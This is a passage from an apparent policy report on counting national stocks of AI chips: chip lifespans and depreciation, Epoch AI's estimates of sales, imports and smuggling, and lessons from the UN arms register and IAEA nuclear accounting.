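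This is a poor test of when the owner will get rid of the chip, though it may be a good test of whether buying it was wise. The owner has already paid for the chip and can't recover that money by unplugging it. Suppose the chip cost $30,000 and the company depreciates it by $6,000 a year over five years. If the chip loses $4,400 a year after that charge, it still brings in $1,600 a year more than it costs to run. An owner with no better use for the space and power would keep it on.

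Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a different reply to Burry's argument in November 2026. Rajgopal reports him saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. That is plausible, since better software gets more work out of the same chip. But software improvements also help new chips, so they don't necessarily close the gap between old and new chips.

### Nvidia's reply, and the problem of scarce power

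Nvidia's response is that owners can put old chips to new uses. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar reports that a company spokesperson pointed to a second-hand market in which owners redeploy older chips for inference (running trained models) or general scientific computing. Only a few companies train the largest models, but many need inference, so a chip could move from training to these other uses and keep generating revenue for five or six years.

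Kshirsagar accepts the logic but doubts that the market for used chips is big enough. Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre products a year when he wrote, and he thinks buyers can't absorb anything like that amount second-hand. Most businesses rent computing from the big cloud companies instead of running their own chips. Those that could house a used H100 are largely the same companies that want to sell theirs. New designs also arrive every 12 to 18 months, so sellers have to find buyers for each wave of used chips before the next one comes.

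Goedecke's most important argument for chip retirement is that a data centre has a fixed supply of power, and newer chips do more work per watt. He roughly estimates that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A site with enough power for 1,000 A100s could run 500 B100s, which would do the work of 2,500 A100s. An owner who can get B100s but not more power therefore has a strong reason to replace A100s that still work.

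In that example, a declaration that counted chips would show the site shrinking by half, even though its capacity rose 2.5 times. The 1,000 A100s might go into storage, to another site with spare power or to a foreign buyer, and only the foreign sale would remove them from the national stock.

How often this happens depends on what is scarcest. Owners replace old chips when power is the bottleneck, but keep them running when new chips are hard to get. The AWS statement suggests that, at least for A100s, Amazon had not yet found it worthwhile to remove whole servers.

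### What old chips rent and sell for

Rental prices should help to settle whether old chips are still useful, but the figures are patchy. H100 rents once exceeded $8 an hour. Kshirsagar cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that on 17 December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. He concludes that rents had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin.

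Electricity alone can't account for that. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the server and the cooling gives about $0.14 an hour, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Staff, networking and the building cost money too, but an H100 at $2.10 an hour was probably still well worth running. More than five years after its release, the A100 was earning nearly two-thirds as much as the H100. Kshirsagar reads the narrow gap as a sign that both prices had hit the floor, but it could equally mean that many customers were happy with the older chip.

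The evidence for 2026 is thinner. MarketStack's *Selling ice, pricing time*, an investment newsletter, puts used H100 prices about 85% below their peak in the 2023 shortage, but says rental prices rose by about 20% going into 2026. It also repeats a claim from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, that older chips such as the A100 and H100 keep 95% of their value. The newsletter reconciles this with the 85% drop by saying that CoreWeave's figure applies to chips already under contract to customers. If so, the figure reflects those contracts more than the price a used chip would fetch on the open market.

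In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that old chips were gaining value. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* covered the interview mainly for his comments on spending. Feeley quotes him as saying that the value of an H100 was "higher than it was last year". Zuckerberg attributed the rise to the continuing shortage of computing power, and added that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after fully depreciating them.

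Zuckerberg has an interest in saying this, because Meta's reported profits depend partly on a long depreciation life. But his remark is consistent with the large fall in rents since 2023, because an owner can have lost most of the purchase price and still be glad to have the chip. If H100 rents rose by 20% from the December 2025 rate, they would reach about $2.50 an hour, still less than a third of the peak.

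Feeley would give used-chip prices the most weight in this debate because management can't set them. Rajgopal is more cautious, noting that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. For a company like Meta, which doesn't sell its chips, he treats the resale price only as a cross-check.

A low resale price doesn't by itself require a write-down either. As Rajgopal explains, American rules require one when the cash a company expects from using and disposing of equipment falls below the equipment's book value, the cost it has yet to depreciate. The test usually covers a group of assets rather than a single chip. A company could therefore own H100s that would sell for far less than their book value and not have to write them down, as long as it still expected enough cash from them.

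### Rebuilding Meta's fleet from public data

Rajgopal thinks the dispute mixes questions that need separate evidence. One is whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years. Another is how much they must spend to keep their competitive position, which can exceed the depreciation charge. A third is whether the investment earns more than it costs to finance. He argues that evidence that chips still work after six years doesn't settle any of these questions, and that a company that replaces its chips quickly has not shown that the old ones were worthless.

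To test how much an outsider can learn, he reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta partly because it doesn't rent out computing power, which makes its accounts easier to read, and partly because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. He wants companies to publish a fleet table that investors can audit.

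A state preparing a compute declaration would need a similar table, but to show other states which chips are still in the country rather than to show investors what the chips are worth. For each chip model, the table would have to give the number in the country at the start and end of the year, and the numbers that arrived and left in between. Without the number that left, even someone who knows every purchase has to guess how many chips remain.

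Using the published depreciation life for that guess can produce large errors. Suppose a company has bought 100 chips a year for many years, and an outsider assumes that each chip leaves the stock when the company finishes depreciating it. With a five-year life, the outsider estimates a stock of 500 chips. If the company then adopts a life of 5.5 years, the estimate rises to 550, although the company has no more chips than before. If the chips actually stay for seven years, the true stock is 700, and both estimates are far too low. The error would be smaller if purchases were growing rapidly, because old chips would be a smaller share of the total.

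Company accounts are also a poor guide to how many chips are in a country. A group's annual report usually combines its subsidiaries worldwide, so moving 10,000 chips from a data centre in Texas to one in Malaysia may leave the company's total equipment unchanged. A sale removes chips from the seller's books even if the buyer is in the same country.

Service life remains the best guide to when chips leave a declared stock, but plausible values vary widely. Most of Titan's GPUs could run for six years, while a shortage of power could lead owners to retire working chips after three or four. Rather than assume an average, a government could get more accurate figures by requiring owners to record each removed chip's serial number, the date it left and whether it was scrapped, sold within the country or exported.

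## Epoch AI's estimates: working out national stocks from chip sales and imports

No government is known to publish a table of the chips that enter and leave its territory. The closest thing to a public compute declaration comes from an outside organization, Epoch AI, which devised the H100e measure described earlier and publishes databases of AI chip sales, owners and imports. Epoch works mostly from flows, estimating how many chips the designers sell each quarter and treating the running total as the stock.

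### From revenue to a number of chips

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to report their revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates how much of the revenue came from AI chips, splits that amount among chip models, and divides each model's revenue by its average price. Multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's H100e rating gives the capacity.

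In the third quarter of 2025, for example, AMD reported $4.34 billion of revenue from its data-centre division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that AI chips accounted for 40–53% of this, or $1.7–2.4 billion. The chip counts, prices and capacities below come from the table Epoch AI generated in January 2026. The revenue column is its counts multiplied by its prices.

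| AMD chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Capacity in H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI300X | $573 million | $12,500 | 45,800 | 1.32 | 60,500 |
| MI325X | $296 million | $15,000 | 19,800 | 1.32 | 26,100 |
| MI350X | $853 million | $23,500 | 36,300 | 2.33 | 84,600 |
| MI355X | $341 million | $27,500 | 12,400 | 2.54 | 31,500 |
| Total | $2.06 billion | | 114,000 | | 203,000 |

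For the MI350X, the calculation is:

$853 million ÷ $23,500 ≈ 36,300 chips

36,300 × 2.33 ≈ 84,600 H100e

Of these figures, AMD published only the $4.34 billion. Epoch AI inferred the product mix from launch dates, known customers and executives' remarks, and took the prices from press reports and analysts. It therefore runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. That range is 27,000 to 47,000 chips for the MI350X and 8,000 to 36,000 for the MI325X.

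Epoch AI needs other methods for companies that make chips mainly for themselves. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. It estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds a profit margin of about 60% of the selling price, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. For Amazon, it starts from two data-centre campuses that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It judges these to be about half of all Trainium2s, so it estimates a total of 2–3 million. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' figures.

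Across all five designers, Epoch AI's figures for that quarter add up to about 2.7 million chips and 3.9 million H100e.

### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI says most of its 90% ranges for one chip type in one quarter span a factor of about two. The best check is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below it.

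That comparison needed some interpretation because Huang claimed 6 million Blackwell GPUs on his slide, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Two governments with the same number of packages could likewise declare GPU totals that differ by a factor of two if only one of them counted this way.

The figures for Huawei are much less certain. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the broker Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, but Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, and settled on an estimate of about 800,000. An official Chinese figure would be most useful here, since outsiders know so little about domestic production.

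Estimates of capacity can also change a lot when the estimated number of chips barely changes. Epoch AI's first release, on 8 January 2026, put the world total above 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Three weeks later, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than previously assumed, and raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their capacity by 36%.

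Epoch AI's figures support its argument for not subtracting retired chips. By the end of September 2025, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 made up about 16% of all the chips in the table but less than 10% of the capacity. Even if owners had scrapped them all, the true capacity would be less than 10% below the running total. The argument is weaker for a single country, because an owner who sells used chips abroad changes two national stocks without changing the world total.

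### Dividing the total among countries

Sales figures alone don't show where the chips went. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Its main result, given on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

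Customs records are useful because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, so most chips cross at least one border before use. In principle, a country's yearly inflow is its imports plus its domestic production, minus the new chips it exports. Adding up these inflows and dividing by the world total gives the country's share. Domestic production matters most for China, since a Huawei chip can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without passing through customs.

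However, customs officers classify goods by broad product codes. Code 8542.31 covers processors of every kind, and OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under it at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue for roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, less than a sixth of that total. Many AI chips also cross borders on circuit boards or inside finished servers, which have different codes.

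Estimating a shipment's computing power from its value also requires knowing which chips it contained. At Epoch AI's prices, $3 million could buy a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, totaling about 180 H100e. It could also buy 250 of the slower H20 chips that Nvidia designed for China, totaling about 37 H100e.

Re-exports are harder to deal with. Hong Kong leads OEC's list of processor importers for 2023, but it is a trading hub and sends many of these goods on, so a count of its imports would include chips that are now elsewhere. According to press accounts, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the roughly 50,000 missing chips may be in China.

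Even a correct customs record may not show who uses the chips, because companies can rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100e abroad in November 2026, roughly a fifth of the computing power available to them. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and an imports database would count those chips in Malaysia's total.

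Epoch AI also has a database of chip owners but, as Epoch AI points out, most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. If a Chinese developer rented American-owned chips in Johor, those chips would be counted under Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use.

ChinaTalk's estimates also depend heavily on the method. Its estimate of the share of China's supply that is rented fell from over a third in April to a fifth, but it had built a new model in between, so the fall isn't evidence that renting declined. An earlier article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. Two analysts independently reached nearly the same answer, one by adding up every known source of chips and the other by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, but ChinaTalk was still confident in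 the total only to within an order of magnitude.

If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the supply, the newer model implies a total of about 6 million. The difference between this total and 2.8 million does not measure growth. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI data on individual computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

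### What smuggling adds

Official records place smuggled chips in the wrong country or omit them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses evidence from both ends of the smuggling route to estimate how many reached China.

On the export side, Epoch AI adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Megaspeed and Supermicro, a server maker whose employees are under indictment, account for most of them. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e.

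On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. With an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, the median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is only about 3% of the world's capacity, so it can safely be left out of a global estimate, but not out of one for China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100e. Records of those legal flows would have missed about a third of China's stock, or between a fifth and more than half across the 90% range.

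Other estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and estimated a total of 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips is 23% higher than Zakaria's, but its capacity estimate is 47% higher because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers were moving newer models, with Blackwells making up about half of the chips in 2025.

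The three estimates fall well within each other's ranges, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's dealer calculation uses the CNAS approach and some of its numbers.

### Why the growth figures differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing capacity, and they look inconsistent until one checks what each measures.

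| What grew | Period | Growth factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 |
| Capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 |
| Capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 |
| New capacity installed in the year | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7 |
| World stock | during 2025 | about 3 |
| World stock | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 |

Epoch AI's early 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, with a 90% range of six to eight. Epoch AI describes it as growth in total available capacity, but the calculation fits a trend to the capacity sold each quarter, so it measures growth in inflow. The October 2026 estimate also measures growth in inflow, but it starts in 2024, leaving out 2023, when H100 sales took off. It puts growth at 2.5-fold a year, a doubling about every nine months. Most of the difference between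 the two doubling times comes from whether 2023 is included.

The stock is a separate quantity, and it can grow faster than sales do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, although newly installed capacity was only 2.7 times that of 2024. The January table shows why this is possible. It puts the stock at the end of 2024 at about 6.9 million H100e, of which 5.3 million had been sold during that year. If sales in 2025 were 2.7 times as large, then:

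stock at the end of 2025 ≈ 6.9 + (2.7 × 5.3) ≈ 21 million H100e

21 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 3.1

The stock at the end of 2024 had built up over so little time that another year of rising sales could triple it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's annual growth factor will gradually fall towards 2.5. The figure of 2.6 for the year to mid-2026 is consistent with that.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has been slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

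### Do national stocks double every year?

The common claim that national stocks double yearly is about right for the number of chips worldwide but too low for their capacity. In Epoch AI's table, the total number of chips sold by the end of September 2025 was 2.1 times the total a year earlier, and their capacity was 3.3 times as large. Both factors are slightly too high because the table leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips sold before 2024.

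The gap between growth in chip numbers and growth in capacity is even larger in quarterly sales. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold rose only 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.7 million, while the capacity sold nearly tripled. Similarly, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% by number between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but doubled by capacity.

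Adding Huawei's Ascend chips to those Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20) gives a rough national series for China. The last two rows of the table add Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggling.

| China's stock | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of legal and domestic chips | 1.65 million | 2.98 million | 1.8 |
| Their capacity in H100e | 0.48 million | 1.09 million | 2.3 |
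| Number including smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 3.45 million | 1.9 |
| Capacity including smuggled chips | 0.64 million | 1.75 million | 2.7 |

China's chips therefore nearly doubled in number, and their capacity more than doubled. The series omits chips from smaller Chinese designers, as well as A100s that Chinese buyers imported before the October 2022 export controls. Including those A100s would lower the growth factors a little.

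There is no comparable series for the United States, but the world total limits how slowly its capacity could have grown. If the American share of world capacity stayed at 72%, American capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as the world's did. If American capacity had only doubled, its share a year earlier would have been 72% × 2.6 ÷ 2, or about 94%. China's legal and domestic chips alone made up more than 6% of world capacity in mid-2025, which would have left nothing for any other country, so American capacity almost certainly more than doubled.

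### When the unit falls behind the chips

All these capacity figures rely on the H100e, which measures only how fast a chip can do 8-bit arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, proposes a measure for inference that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is doing agentic work, meaning tasks with many steps.

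A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload that the index assumes. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already stored in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The chip has to keep reading this stored data as the model works, so one with fast arithmetic but slow memory would spend much of its time waiting.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. A GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in complete systems, has eight times the capacity of an H200 by the index, but only about 2.5 times by 8-bit arithmetic. Li reports in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to mid-2026. Capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold over the same period.

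Suppose one country declares 2.5 million H200s and another declares 1 million GB300s. Each has about 2.5 million H100e, but by Li's index the second country could serve about three times as many agentic requests.

The index leaves out differences in software and in the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI tested GB300s with an AI model called Kimi K3, the chips handled only about half the work that the index predicted. If older chips fall equally short, the growth estimate is unaffected. But if the shortfall is limited to the B300 and GB300, which supplied about 47% of the estimated inference capacity in mid-2026, the growth factor would drop from 4.6 to somewhere above 3.5, which is still well above 2.6.

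Inference capacity's lead may not keep growing this quickly, and Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. On the index, Nvidia's next system, the VR200, is about 2.2 times better than the GB300, a far smaller gain than the eightfold improvement from the H200 to the GB300.

The choice of unit matters particularly for China because of the H20. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed to comply with American export limits but gave it more memory than an H100. At the end of 2025, H20s made up half of China's legally imported and domestically made chips but about a fifth of their capacity in H100e. The H100e figure probably understates how much inference China can do with its H20s.

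## The UN Register of Conventional Arms: declaring transfers without stocks

Epoch AI has to estimate how many chips cross borders because governments don't tell each other. Since 1993, however, many governments have sent yearly reports of their major weapons imports and exports to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which is public. The UN requests figures for these transfers but only invites states to add how many weapons they hold and how many they buy from their own factories.

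The register dates from 9 December 1991. According to the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in armaments* (1991), 150 states voted for it, none voted against and two abstained. Supporters wanted to expose "excessive and destabilizing" arms build-ups before they led to war, especially in the Middle East.

### What goes into a return

The register covers seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) explains that the UN chose these weapons because they are indispensable to an attacker. Since 2017 the UN has also asked for data on small arms, such as rifles.

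Each state's yearly report, called a return, gives the number of items in each category and the country they went to or came from. Naming the model is optional. China's published return for 2010 lists 54 battle tanks exported to Morocco but not their model. A state that traded nothing can file a "nil" return.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the register, explains what counts as a transfer in its guide for officials, *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023). Ownership and control of the weapon must pass to another state. If a country sends 20 tanks to its own troops abroad, neither it nor the host country reports them. If it later sells those tanks to the host country, both countries should report them, even though the tanks don't move. Each government decides the date of a transfer for itself.

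### A hundred tanks that only one side reported

The exporter and the importer report the same transfer separately, so anyone can compare the two returns. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, found that Hungary had reported importing 100 T-72M1 tanks from Belarus in 1996. Belarus had reported no exports to Hungary for that or any earlier year.

Wezeman gives three innocent explanations for mismatches like this. Governments may read the categories differently, count a transfer in different years, or disagree about whether it was a transfer at all. The first doesn't apply here, because a T-72 is plainly a battle tank and Belarus hadn't listed exports to Hungary in any category. Belarus could have counted the tanks in a later year, but not an earlier one. It could also have thought the deal was not a transfer. The United States, for example, doesn't report weapons it leases or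 lends, because it still owns them, but recipients often do report them. Otherwise, Belarus left the tanks out by mistake or on purpose.

Hungary had no obvious reason to report 100 tanks it hadn't received, so they probably did arrive. The two returns can't confirm this, but a declaration of holdings might. Hungary and Belarus both belonged to the CFE Treaty, whose members exchanged figures for their tank holdings every year, so the other members could also check those figures for the tanks.

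### Most returns don't match

For 2017, exporters' returns contained 306 entries, each covering a transfer to one country. Wezeman found that 81 of these were for relevant weapons sent to countries that had also filed a return. Only 20 of the 81 had a counterpart in the importer's return, even though he counted entries as matching when their numbers differed by up to 25%. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) had earlier checked 50 cases in which both countries had filed. The numbers agreed exactly in five cases and differed in six. In the other 39, only one of the two countries had reported the transfer.

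Some of these errors come from governments with plenty of staff. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt in 2013, but SIPRI found that only eight had arrived before Washington suspended most military aid. The other 12 followed in 2015. Britain reported exporting eight Typhoon fighters in 2014, while the manufacturer said it had delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on export licences, not deliveries.

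The United States reported the first 18 of the 36 attack helicopters it sent to South Korea but not the other 18, which it delivered in 2017, and South Korea filed no return for that year. Anyone who added up the American returns would have counted only half the helicopters South Korea had bought.

More detailed returns make mismatches easier to explain. When the United States began to name the models it exported, the Acronym Institute could explain many of the differences between American and importers' figures. This is another reason to declare chips by vintage, since 1,000 H100s are easier to find in another country's return than 1,000 "accelerators". The institute also thought some mismatches were probably healthy, because two governments whose returns always agree may have settled the figures beforehand.

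### Why holdings and home production stayed voluntary

Some governments wanted a much wider register from the start. Amendments apparently proposed by Egypt in November 1991, a few weeks before the vote, would have added weapons production and stockpiles (UN General Assembly, *General and complete disarmament*, 1991). The final resolution was a compromise. It called on states to report transfers and invited them to include holdings and domestic production until the Assembly could agree to expand the register.

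The main objection to this arrangement is that it treats states unequally. A country that buys its tanks abroad has to disclose them, while a country that builds its own does not. Government experts who reviewed the register for the United Nations (2016) discussed whether this made the register "inherently discriminatory" and discouraged states from taking part.

The argument against declaring stocks is secrecy, and the experts accepted that holdings were sensitive for some states. Wezeman notes that Britain and Japan, which are among the most open countries about their arms, both withhold the size of their missile stocks on grounds of national security. He suggests this is because missiles are ammunition, and ammunition stocks often reveal more about a country's ability to fight than the number of its tanks or ships does.

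Experts have reviewed the register about every three years without changing this arrangement. The 1997 group got the UN to publish whatever states volunteered about holdings and production. The 2016 group considered requesting production figures on the same basis as imports, but recommended only that the UN keep inviting states to provide them. Production figures are still voluntary in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the latest request to governments.

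Few governments accept the invitation to declare their holdings and domestic production. In 2015, 25 of the 54 states that filed a return included their holdings. Between 2012 and 2015, an average of ten states a year included domestic production, down from 21 in the previous four years.

The reviews have done more to update the list of weapons. The 2003 group lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres, and the 2006 group lowered the minimum size for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. But the experts began discussing armed drones in 2006 and did not recommend adding them to the title of a category until 2016. That ten-year delay is more than twice the median frontier life of a modern chip design, so a list of chips would need to be revised much faster.

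### Visible importers and invisible producers

By 2015, Saudi Arabia had never filed a return, but the register included its purchases because its suppliers had reported them. SIPRI's *Arms Watch*, a book about the register's first year, compiles an import return for Saudi Arabia from the suppliers' figures.

India's return for 2014 included details that SIPRI found useful, but it left out a substantial number of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that Indian factories had assembled from kits or built under licence. Exporters generally don't report kits, and importers sometimes treat the finished weapons as domestic production, which India doesn't report. A tank can therefore leave Russia as a kit and enter service with the Indian army without either government reporting it.

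A country that designs and builds all its own weapons is even harder to track through the Register, because it could double its tank force in a year and still truthfully file a nil return.

The register also leaves out weapons a country held before 1992 and those it has since scrapped or lost, so even perfect reports would not show how many weapons it has now.

### Fewer states report, but most big exporters still do

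The number of states filing returns peaked at 124 in 2001, by Wezeman's count. The United Nations review gives 113 for 2007 and 52 for 2012. According to SIPRI, the number fell to a record low of 41 in 2021, then rose to 56 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. It seems to have stayed at around 70 since.

Most of the early fall in returns came from states with nothing to report. Nil returns fell from about 60 of 113 returns (53%) in 2007 to 13 of 52 (25%) in 2012, which accounts for about 47 of the 61 fewer returns.

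Many states that had imports to report also stopped reporting them. On average, 42 states a year reported imports from 2008 to 2011, but only 27 did from 2012 to 2015. The number reporting exports held steady at about 31. For 2017, nine of the ten largest exporters filed a return, compared with three of the ten largest importers.

The big exporters keep reporting, so UNODA estimates that the register still captures well over 90% of international transfers in its seven categories. Low participation has harmed cross-checking more than coverage. Half of the exporters' 306 entries for 2017 were for countries that had filed no report, so those entries could not be checked against the importer's figures. The loss is greater when a large exporter does not report. Russia, then the world's second-largest exporter, did not report for 2022, so its sales that year are in the register only if the buyer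 reported them.

The 2016 experts considered several reasons for the decline. Some states may find the register irrelevant to their own security, particularly where small arms cause most of the deaths. Some resent the unequal treatment of importers and producers, and others lack the staff or records to compile a report. States may also prioritize treaties that require them to report.

Open opposition to the register doesn't seem to explain why states fail to report. Of the 163 states that voted for a resolution supporting it in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed nothing from 2011 to 2015.

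A legal obligation seems to increase reporting. The Arms Trade Treaty requires almost the same data from its members, and Wezeman found that 61% of the states bound to report under it did so for 2017, while 25% of UN members reported to the register. This comparison overstates the effect of the obligation a little, since countries that join such a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway. But 18 countries sent their figures to the treaty's secretariat and not to the register, so a lack of records can't explain why they didn't report to both.

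The UN has since made reporting easier. A nil return can now remain valid for up to three years, and since 2022 members of the treaty have been able to choose to have their treaty reports sent to the register automatically. These changes may explain part of the recovery after 2021.

### Chips that cross borders and chips that don't

If exporters reported their shipments, a similar register for chips would cover most of the stock of a country that buys from Taiwan, even if that country reported nothing. It would miss Huawei accelerators that never leave China. Chips that Chinese companies finish using imported silicon would raise the same problem as India's kits. Two of the UN's rules would also have to change. States are supposed to report only transfers between UN members, and Taiwan isn't one. If a transfer required a change of ownership, an American company could also ship thousands of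 its own chips to its data centre in Malaysia without either government having to report them.

The yearly timetable would also be a problem. Returns for each calendar year are due by the following 31 May, and in 2015 only 21 of the 54 states that reported met that deadline. The United Nations (2025) published its collection of returns for 2024 on 22 July 2025, almost 19 months after the start of the year they covered. Suppose a country imports all its chips, its stock doubles every year, and other states keep an accurate running total from its returns. On 31 May, their total for the previous 31 December would cover about 75% of the actual stock. By the time the next return was due, that total would be 17 months old and cover about 37%. States could shorten this delay by reporting each change soon after it happens, as they do for nuclear material.

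## Nuclear material accounting: reporting every change and checking it by a count

Countries without nuclear weapons report changes in their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within two months, and their plant operators periodically measure what they hold. The agency compares the two and asks about any difference. A government that wanted to declare its stock of chips and their arrivals and departures could borrow most of its rules from this system.

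The rules come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Every country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on it. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The treaty does not require this of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, so the two countries with the most AI chips have never had to let the IAEA account for all their nuclear material.

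States report to the agency, which is not allowed to share what it learns with other governments, except for details its governing board needs. A state that refused to show a rival its chip inventory might show it to a similar agency, but the rival would then have to trust that agency's conclusions.

### The first report and the monthly updates

A state first reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA. If its agreement takes effect on 12 May, for example, the report gives its holdings as of 31 May and is due by 30 June. The IAEA can send inspectors to check the report. It then keeps its own inventory of the country's material, which it updates from later reports.

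A false initial report can distort the inventory for years, because later reports only add to or subtract from it. In 1992, IAEA investigations revealed that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). A first chip declaration that left out smuggled chips would distort the inventory in the same way, even if the government carefully reported every later purchase.

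For accounting purposes, a country's nuclear sites are divided into material balance areas. An area can be a whole reactor or one part of a factory, provided the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take an inventory of what is inside. A data centre with controlled entrances would fit this definition well.

When the amount in an area changes, the state must send an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, so a shipment on 1 January may go unreported until 2 March. The reporting form in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangements, General Part* (2017) has fields for the date, the type of change and the receiver. Imports, exports, transfers between sites, accidental losses and radioactive decay all count as changes. Decay removes half of any plutonium-241 in about 14 years.

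On this timetable, the IAEA's figures for a country are at most about 61 days old if the state reports on time. If a country's chip stock doubled every year, a total that old would cover 89% of the actual stock. New START's five-day deadline would raise this to 99%, but monthly reports would avoid most of the delay seen in the UN's arms register.

The agency also matches shipments with receipts, within a country and across borders. It sends governments the results twice a year and asks for any follow-up information it needs, according to its safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022). Under a similar system, someone would have asked Belarus about the 100 tanks that Hungary reported.

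### Comparing the records with a count

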